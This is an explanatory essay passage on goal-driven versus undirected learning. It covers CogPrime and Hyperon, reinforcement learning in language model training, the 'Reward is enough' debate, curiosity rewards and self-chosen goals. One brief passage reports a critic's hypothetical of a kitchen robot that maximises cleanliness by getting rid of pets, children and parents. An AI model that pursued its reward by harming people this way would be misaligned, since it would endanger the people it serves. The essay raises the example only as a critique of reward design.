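The other reason is that different processes can help each other when one of them gets stuck, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. If the system is reasoning about a goal and runs out of promising steps, it can create some new concepts and try again. Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, expresses the benefit as a comparison of costs:

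cost of translating the problem + cost of solving it by another process + cost of translating the answer back < cost of continuing alone

If a process would need 100 steps to continue alone, and another process could do the work in 20 with 10 steps of translation each way, the detour takes 40 steps and saves 60. Goertzel conjectures that such detours often save steps in systems with limited computing power, but he hasn't proved it.

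In 2021, Goertzel described all of a mind's processes as specialised versions of one general procedure, in which a system forms a model that fits its observations and then uses the model to infer which procedures will achieve its goals. Only the second step depends on goals, so a system could form much of its model before it had any.

### How much of CogPrime exists?

Programmers implemented parts of CogPrime in OpenCog, an open-source software project. In 2007 and 2008, they used a version of it to control dogs in a virtual world. According to Goertzel's overview, the dogs learned new behaviour from imitation and reinforcement, and responded to simple language. They also explored spontaneously, and their memories of exploring influenced their later learning. Goertzel says they were not nearly as intelligent as real dogs. Preliminary experiments with a small humanoid robot followed in 2009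 and 2010, using what he calls an extremely simplistic connection between OpenCog and the software that moved the robot.

These prototypes show that goal-oriented and spontaneous processes can run in the same program, but not that the combination learns better. Showing that would require comparing the dogs with otherwise identical ones that couldn't explore spontaneously. Similarly, the 2017 paper says that two ways of forming concepts should clearly help each other, but that nobody had yet studied this systematically.

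The project has since split. OpenCog's page describes the network that stores the Atoms as active and stable as of 2025, but lists the original programs for probabilistic reasoning, attention and evolutionary learning as "fossils", which taught the developers something but proved unworkable. Goertzel's group evidently still thinks the ideas behind those programs are worth pursuing, because it has included all three in its plans for Hyperon, a new system it is building largely from scratch.

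### Goals that come and go in Hyperon

Goertzel and colleagues intend Hyperon to support strongly goal-driven systems, self-organising networks with no built-in notion of a goal, and systems that are "substantially but not entirely goal-driven". A programmer can give the system its top-level goals, or the system can create them itself through concept formation and the spread of attention. They think a combination is probably best.

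This goes further than CogPrime's division of labour, because spontaneous activity now produces some of the goals as well as knowledge that helps to achieve them. The idea comes partly from David Weinbaum, whose 2018 doctoral thesis describes intelligence as a self-organising process. In his view, an intelligent system maintains itself as a distinct individual while also trying to grow into something more. Goals may emerge from this process and guide the system for a while before others replace them. Goertzel, who had long defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, says that Weinbaum made him reconsider his fixation on goals. He also sees this pattern in his own life, since he often redefines or abandons goals while pursuing them.

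His experience makes the idea plausible for people but is weak evidence that a machine should work this way. A person who abandons a goal may be serving a more lasting one, such as having an interesting life. A system that can replace its goals is also hard to evaluate, because failing at the old goal may only mean that the system has replaced it.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes a way to keep changes of this kind under control. It describes a conversational agent with needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty and caring for the user. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, much as a body regulates its temperature, so giving the user more care is not better once they have received enough. Two higher goals, based on Weinbaum's ideas, pull the agent towards stability and growth.

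The design requires each update to bring any two motivational states closer together, apart from a small allowance, so that small disturbances do not grow into large changes in behaviour. For example, if each update must at least halve the distance and there is no allowance, two states that start 8 units apart are at most 4 apart after one update and at most 2 apart after the next.

Regulating needs is different from maximising them, but a reward function can still express it. A designer could give a reward of 0 when a need is within its range and a penalty that grows as the need moves further outside it. An agent that maximised this reward would provide enough care and then stop.

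### Language models: prediction first, reward later

A modern language model is also partly goal-driven, though in a different way. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training increases the probability of the one that actually comes next. The error is

−log₂(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

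If the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.25, the error is 2 bits. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the error falls to 1 bit.

Later, developers train the model by reinforcement learning. Sometimes the reward comes from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer instead.

The replay test separates these stages fairly well. Suppose the developers decide that the finished model should write poetry instead of solving equations. A given passage of text still produces the same correction in pretraining, but the same answer may now earn a different reward in reinforcement learning. However, developers also choose the pretraining text, and they may include more mathematics because they want a model that is good at it. Many also fine-tune the model between the two stages on examples of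 good answers. They choose the examples to suit their purposes, but this stage has no reward.

### How large is the reward stage?

In 2022 the reward stage used very little computing compared with pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took another 60, about 1.6% of the two combined.

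By 2025 the share was larger and varied widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for its V3 model and about 147,000 more to turn it into the reasoning model R1. This second stage was mostly reinforcement learning and made up about 5% of the total. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek said it used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. xAI claimed in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, which would put the share at around half. Few other developers of leading models publish such figures.

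Reinforcement learning can account for a larger share of a model's training compute than of its learning, because much of the compute goes into generating attempts. If a model writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and learns only whether the final answer was right, it receives at most one bit of feedback. In pretraining, it would receive a correction for every token in a text of that length.

Another approach is to count how many of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed. Training those parameters alone produced almost the same model. However, Zhu and colleagues argue in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) that the rest may only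 appear unchanged, because computers store parameters with limited precision and rounding hides very small changes. A small change can also have a large effect on behaviour, so neither measure shows how much the reward stage matters.

### Does reward add abilities or select among them?

Yue and colleagues took up this question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

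1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. It solves 5% of them on average with one attempt at each, and over 99% with 100 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance on the first problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. The average solved rises to 30% with one attempt but falls to about 50% with 100.

Yue and colleagues compared models trained on reward with the original models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at a problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that training on reward had mainly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find.

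Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that giving random rewards to a language model trained for mathematics raised its score on a standard test by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had. Random rewards did not help other families of models in the same way. Wu and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that the improved model had probably seen some of the test problems in pretraining. They found that only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated problems.

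Other experiments suggest that reward can add abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model couldn't solve however many attempts it had. Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model invented operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in a row. The model then combined more than two, which it had never practised. It didn't learn to do this when they trained it to imitate correct solutions instead.

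These findings are compatible, because a short reward stage on familiar kinds of problem can mostly select among existing abilities, while a longer one, or one with suitable tasks, can build new abilities from old ones. Even in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model had learned the individual operations before it practised combining them. Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models, and the balance between selecting and building abilities may be different in the largest ones.

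### Is prediction itself a goal?

Pretraining also has a goal, if a goal can be any objective. The objective is to predict text, and prediction error ranks models by how well they do it. It can even be written as a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, with the discount factor set to zero. But if any objective counts, then goals direct all of a language model's training, as well as the training of almost any machine that learns by reducing an error. Ram and Leake avoided a similar problem by not counting a built-in procedure as a goal.

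But this objective isn't to change anything in the world. In ordinary pretraining, the text already exists, and the model's predictions don't affect what comes next. Unlike Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which could act, the model therefore gets no practice at making what it observes more predictable.

A pretrained model may still represent goals. Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that predicting what people write can require representing what they want. For example, a model can better predict how a letter of complaint continues if it infers that the writer wants a refund. It can use that inference without having that goal itself, and the writer's goal doesn't direct what the model learns.

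To decide how much of a system's learning is goal-driven, it is therefore more useful to count only goals for outcomes the system is meant to produce, such as a correct answer or a delivered parcel. By this standard, a language model learns partly by goals, but those goals are its developers' objectives, and the model need not represent them. CogPrime, by contrast, explicitly represents the goals that direct its learning.

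### Breadth and share

These systems therefore differ in two separate ways. The first is the range of goals their objectives can express. A fixed Markov reward can express the fewest, rewards that can depend on the whole history can express more, and some objectives cannot be expressed as expected reward at all. The second is how much of their learning goals direct, from none to all of it.

| System | Breadth of the objective | Share of learning that goals direct |
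|---|---|---|
| Q-learning courier | Narrow: a fixed Markov reward | All |
| Agent that must visit two rooms equally often | Broad: no fixed reward makes this the only best choice | All |
| Q-learning courier that also maps every street it passes | Narrow: a fixed Markov reward | Part |
| Language model with a reward stage | Wider: the reward can depend on the whole answer | Part, probably a small one in the older models |
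| CogPrime | Wider: several explicit goals, which can depend on the history | Part, but nobody has measured it |
| Self-organising network with no goals | None | None |

The first courier is fully reward-driven. The agent with two rooms is fully goal-driven in the sense that a broader objective directs everything it learns. The mapping courier, the language model and CogPrime are all partly goal-driven.

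Moving from reward-driven to goal-driven systems widens the objective, while moving from goal-driven to partly goal-driven systems reduces the share of learning that depends on the objective. These are separate changes, so the three kinds of system can't be ranked on a single line from narrow to general. The mapping courier makes only the second change. It learns things that no goal required, but its objective is as narrow as the ordinary Q-learner's, so it isn't more general than the agent with two rooms.

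The two steps also solve different problems. If the robot's reward can't express the owner's goal about delivery order, the robot needs a wider objective, and mapping more streets won't help. If the owner later decides to send the robot to the market instead of the harbour, the old objective is already broad enough to describe the new task, but the robot needs a map that includes the market.

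## Can learning without a set goal be explained as reward-seeking?

When the courier robot maps a cul-de-sac on its way to the harbour, it seems to learn something that no goal required. A sceptic might say that the robot is still seeking reward. Perhaps it maps streets because a good map earns it more reward in the long run, or perhaps an internal mechanism rewards it for each new discovery. If these explanations covered all undirected learning, every system that seemed only partly goal-driven would be a reward-seeker whose reward we had overlooked.

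### The argument of "Reward is enough"

The DeepMind researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended a general version of the long-run explanation in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough". Their claim is about where abilities come from, unlike Sutton's reward hypothesis.

AI researchers have usually given each ability its own objective. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides on the paper, gives object recognition as the usual objective for perception. Silver and colleagues argue that one reward could produce all the abilities together:

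- In a rich environment, even a simple reward is hard to maximise.
- An agent that maximises it well must have whatever abilities this takes.
- So learning to maximise the reward will produce those abilities, without a separate objective for each.

Suppose a kitchen robot's only reward is for cleanliness. To maximise this reward, the robot presumably has to see which utensils are dirty, remember where they are, and work out from conversation when a mess is likely. It may also need the social skill to persuade young children to make less mess.

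The courier robot's map fits this argument well, because knowing that the cul-de-sac has no way out helps when a road closes and the robot needs a detour. But the argument only explains why the robot might have the ability to make maps. By the replay test, the reward still doesn't direct what the robot puts on them.

### Is the argument circular?

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat objects that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and then measure success by reward. Their claim that maximising reward produces intelligence would then mean only that maximising reward produces the ability to maximise reward. Roitblat compares this reasoning to that of a Molière character who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

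Sutton came close to accepting part of this in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), when he said that a system with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". However, the claim about particular abilities isn't true by definition. We can test, without mentioning reward, whether a robot remembers where it left a plate, and a robot without that memory might still keep a kitchen clean by checking every cupboard each time.

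The claim can therefore be shown to be false, but only if its defenders say in advance what would count against it. Otherwise, if a trained robot turned out to have no language, they could always reply that its kitchen was too simple or that it hadn't maximised its reward well enough.

### Can reward create anything new?

Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among alternatives that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level, but its designers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board and a method for searching through possible moves.

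In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) makes a similar point about error correction. The simplest way to protect a message from errors is to send it several times, and a learner could use reward to find the best number of repetitions. But Glukhov thinks an agent trained on a single reward could never invent block codes, which give the same protection with much less extra data by attaching a short summary to each block.

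In the AIhub interview, Sutton said that reward is enough to define the problem but not to solve it. An agent still needs a good learning method and a model of the world. This answers the objection about AlphaZero, but it also makes the thesis less striking than the paper's title suggests.

Selection can also produce more than the critics say it can, because a learner can combine small, familiar actions into sequences that nobody planned. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaZero discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Glukhov doesn't prove that a similar process couldn't produce a new kind of code.

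### Who decides what the reward should be?

Glukhov also objects that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of everything that makes a mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. Someone has to tell the robot what it must not do. A designer can build such constraints into the reward, but the robot then relies partly on a person's intelligence, and the designer has to check the constraints again whenever a new child or pet joins the household.

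Glukhov's example suggests that a reward can be enough to produce intelligence but not enough to produce the behaviour we want. It doesn't refute the claim about abilities, because a robot that could outwit an entire family would need perception, planning and a fair amount of social intelligence. Glukhov adds that real agents face conflicts between objectives that have no common unit, which is also the subject of another published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*.

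Silver and Sutton's essay puts more emphasis on where rewards come from. They expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. Rewards would measure the consequences of actions, such as changes in a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than an expert's advance opinion of the actions. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, while an expert judging only the recipe may reject a good one.

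Silver and Sutton repeat the argument that a single reward of this kind may be enough for broad intelligence. But they accept that a useful assistant also has to do what its user wants, so they propose a reward function that can change. For example, if a user asks to get fitter, a neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into one number for the agent to maximise, and the user's feedback adjusts the network. If the network rewarded only steps at first and the user ended up exhausted, the user's complaint would shift some of the weight from steps to sleep.

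This partly answers Glukhov, because people can add constraints when they see the need, although Silver and Sutton say there is no guarantee that the reward will align perfectly with what people want. It also supports part of his point, because a person's goal determines what the reward is, even though the agent still maximises reward.

### Rewards supposed after the fact

Glukhov compares "Reward is enough" to economic models in which people only pursue wealth. He says a typical innovator can expect little or no gain, and many criminals could earn more by legal means. We can make the model fit these people by adding rewards such as a sense of calling, but then it is hard to say what they are maximising.

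Roitblat recalls a similar complaint by the linguist Noam Chomsky about the psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory of language. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that something about the painting led to a reward for that word in the past. The person might equally have said "hideous" or suggested lunch, and Skinner would have to make the same kind of assumption.

We could treat undirected learning in the same way, by supposing that whenever an animal explores without any visible reward, there is an invisible one. This explains something only if we say what the invisible reward is and what behaviour it predicts.

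### Curiosity as a reward

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated if a person or animal does it for its own sake. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats that cross electrified grids to reach somewhere new. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

On Welch's account, novelty would be a secondary reinforcer, which these animals like because it has led to food or another basic reward in the past. Barto gives two reasons to doubt this. Children start exploring very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that novelty leads to reward. Secondary reinforcers also lose their power if the basic reward stops following them, but the chance to explore stays attractive.

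Barto instead treats curiosity as a basic reward of its own. He points out that the learner in the usual diagram of reinforcement learning is only one component of an animal or robot. The learner's environment includes the rest of the body and brain, where all reward signals arise. Inner motives therefore fit the diagram, even though it shows rewards coming from the environment. The learning process is the same whether food or surprise triggers the reward signal.

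An engineer could give the courier robot a curiosity reward like this:

total reward = parcels delivered + weight × curiosity reward

One option is to set the curiosity reward equal to the robot's prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what it observed. Another is to reward learning progress, the amount by which that error has fallen. Suppose the robot predicts how long each street will take, and its average errors in minutes are:

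| Street | Error last week | Error this week | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar main road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newly found cul-de-sac | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Market street with random crowds | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If the robot is rewarded for prediction error, it goes to the market street, where it will never learn to predict the crowds. Rewarding learning progress instead sends it to the cul-de-sac, where it makes 4 minutes of progress. If this reward has a weight of 0.5 and the detour means delivering one parcel fewer, the robot gains 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. Once its progress falls below 2 minutes, the detour would lower its total reward, so it goes back to its deliveries. This kind of curiosity fades as there is less left to learn, much as a person gets bored.

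### Choosing where to look and learning from what you see

So a curiosity reward can explain why the robot drives into the cul-de-sac, but not what it learns there. The robot corrects its map by comparing what it predicted with what its camera shows, and this correction doesn't use the reward. Even if the choice of route is reward-seeking, the mapping is still undirected.

Barto similarly distinguishes between learning from a surprise and being motivated by one. He cites the psychologist Edward Tolman, who held that animals are always learning maps of their surroundings, whatever their motives and whether or not they get a reward. In an experiment Tolman published with Charles Honzik in 1930, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food. When food appeared at the end, they quickly made as few errors as rats that had always found food there.

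Curiosity may have rewarded the rats for wandering, but that would explain only why they entered each passage, not how they remembered where it led.

One could also call every improvement in a map a reward, just as one can rewrite a language model's prediction error as a reward. But Barto distinguishes correcting errors from maximising reward by when the search can end. Someone looking for a particular website can stop once they find it, while someone looking for the best-tasting wine would in principle have to try them all.

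### Who chose the internal reward?

The courier's engineer chose whether to reward prediction error or learning progress, and this choice determined whether the robot went to the market or the cul-de-sac. Evolution is the obvious candidate for the engineer's role in animals. Barto describes simulations in which Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward functions. Each agent learned from its own reward function, but the researchers judged it by a separate measure of evolutionary fitness across several environments. The results suggested that rewarding exploration and play as well as eating can make agents fitter, because what they learn becomes useful later.

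Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success could count as one of the rewards behind natural intelligence. Glukhov replies that evolution has no such objective. Organisms vary and spread into available niches, and most of the variation doesn't affect their fitness.

Even if evolution maximises fitness, animals don't learn from a fitness signal. A monkey that presses a bar to look out of the window may be curious because curious monkeys left more descendants. That would explain where its reward function came from, but it wouldn't mean the monkey is trying to have descendants.

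### Learning from a goal received seconds ago

An experimenter can make an abstract picture work like a reward in seconds, even though evolution can't have prepared people to want that particular picture. In a study released as a preprint in 2020 and published in 2022, Samuel McDougle, Anne Collins and colleagues told people to treat certain unfamiliar images as goals. People learned which responses produced these images, and brain circuits that respond to familiar rewards also responded to the images.

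Molinaro and Collins (*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, 2025) studied why this kind of learning is harder than learning from points. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, participants first saw two abstract images labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct answer produced the goal image. Each block had 72 trials, 12 per picture.

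In one experiment, which analysed data from 54 people, the goal blocks used between one and four pairs of images. People learned better from points than from even a single pair (p = 0.001), and their performance fell as the number of pairs rose. They recognised the desired outcome about equally well in every condition, so they hadn't simply lost track of the current goal.

Molinaro and Collins think that people at first hold a goal in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning the keys. If the goals have something in common, people can compress them into a simple rule, such as "all goal images are purple", and eventually apply it without effort. To test this, the researchers gave another group (51 people in the analysis) the same number of goal images in every goal block. In some blocks, one feature identified all the goals; for example, every goal shape was filled in. In others,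 people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned the keys better when one feature was enough (p = 0.002).

These results give some support to both sides. Once people had a goal, its image seemed to work much like an ordinary reward. But the goal came first and determined what counted as a reward, which reverses the order in Welch's account. He could reply that people have often received rewards for following instructions. This may explain why the participants made an effort, but not how a picture they had only just seen could replace points.

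The experimenters also supplied every goal, so the study can't show how people choose goals for themselves.

### An agent that sets its own objectives

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a rule for how an agent chooses its goals. On the lower level, the agent pursues a goal it has already chosen, with a reward of 1 for being in the goal state and 0 otherwise. On the upper level, it chooses the next goal by looking for one that will turn out better than it currently expects. If it chose the goal with the highest expected return instead, it would keep going back to the nearest easy one.

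The prediction error here is the one from Q-learning, with states in place of actions:

error = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state − estimated value of the current state

Gershman's agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these errors. The next state's estimate is added in one error and subtracted in the following one, so all the estimates cancel except the first. If the estimates stay fixed during the calculation, this leaves

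expected prediction error = actual value of pursuing the goal − the agent's current estimate

Suppose the courier correctly values the harbour at 0.9. It values the market at 0.2 when the real value is 0.6, and a hilltop at 0.8 when the real value is 0.3. The expected prediction errors are 0, 0.4 and −0.5, so it should choose the market. As it gets better at reaching the market, its estimate rises to 0.6, the expected error falls to 0, and it moves on. It also gains nothing by declaring everything rewarding, because it would then expect those rewards and they would no longer surprise it.

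Gershman calls this standard a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own estimates. He thinks it could explain some of children's play. In experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, most four- and five-year-olds told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach. Children invited to play a game to get the pencil tended to choose one they had to jump for. Gershman suggests that jumping teaches the children more about their abilities because its outcome is less predictable, but they may simply like jumping.

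One difficulty is that the agent has to know which of its estimates are too low without knowing the correct values. Gershman says the framework isn't yet a complete, practical algorithm. He also acknowledges that one can always rewrite the two levels as a single Markov decision process by adding the agent's internal state to the environment's state. Formally, then, his agent is still a reward maximiser, and it generates its own goals by a rule it didn't choose.

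### Goals that nobody chose

Adding another level to choose this rule would only raise the question of what chose that level. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, whose work on "open-ended intelligence" influenced Hyperon, avoid this regress by letting goals emerge from a self-organising process instead of starting with an objective. The same process forms the agent and its boundary with the world, and no function needs to exist in advance to select the goals.

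Suppose a robot contains many small programs that keep changing how they influence one another. Arrangements that let the battery run down stop working, so the ones that last are those that happen to keep it charged. After a while the robot behaves as if it had the goal of staying charged, although nobody defined a reward for this.

No program here receives a survival score or uses one to adjust itself, so someone defending the reward explanation by calling survival the reward would be describing the outcome without identifying a signal that produced it. The more serious problem for Weinbaum and Veitas is that their account doesn't predict which goals will emerge, whereas Gershman's does, at least in principle.

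### What observations would favour each view?

"Reward is enough" would gain support if an agent with no human data learned from a single reward in a rich environment and developed abilities that researchers had named in advance. The record so far is mixed. Silver and Sutton write that agents trained in simulators with a clear reward mastered many games but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. Models trained on human text acquired a much wider range of skills, mostly by predicting text, which is the kind of separate objective that should be unnecessary if the thesis is right. However, the simulators were far less rich than the environments the thesis is about.

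If curiosity works as a reward, animals should give up more food to explore when there is more to learn, and stop doing so when there is nothing left to learn. An experimenter could test whether curiosity also explains what animals learn by carrying rats through a maze, so that they make no choices. If the rats still learned the layout, a reward for choosing to explore couldn't explain their learning.

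To test Gershman's proposal, researchers could ask people how well they expect to do at various tasks, measure how well they do, and see which task they choose next. Earlier studies found that people prefer tasks at which they are improving, but a reward for learning progress would also produce this preference. The two proposals differ when someone discovers that a task is harder than they thought. Their prediction has become more accurate, which counts as learning progress, but they did worse than they expected. An agent that seeks learning progress may be drawn to such tasks, while Gershman's agent avoids them.

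Weinbaum and Veitas's view is the hardest to test. Researchers could record a system over a long period, find the reward function or rule for choosing goals that best fits the first half of the record, and use it to predict the system's goals in the second half. Accurate predictions would suggest that the system had a stable objective from the start. Repeated failures would strengthen the case for self-organisation only gradually, because the researchers might not have found the right function or rule.
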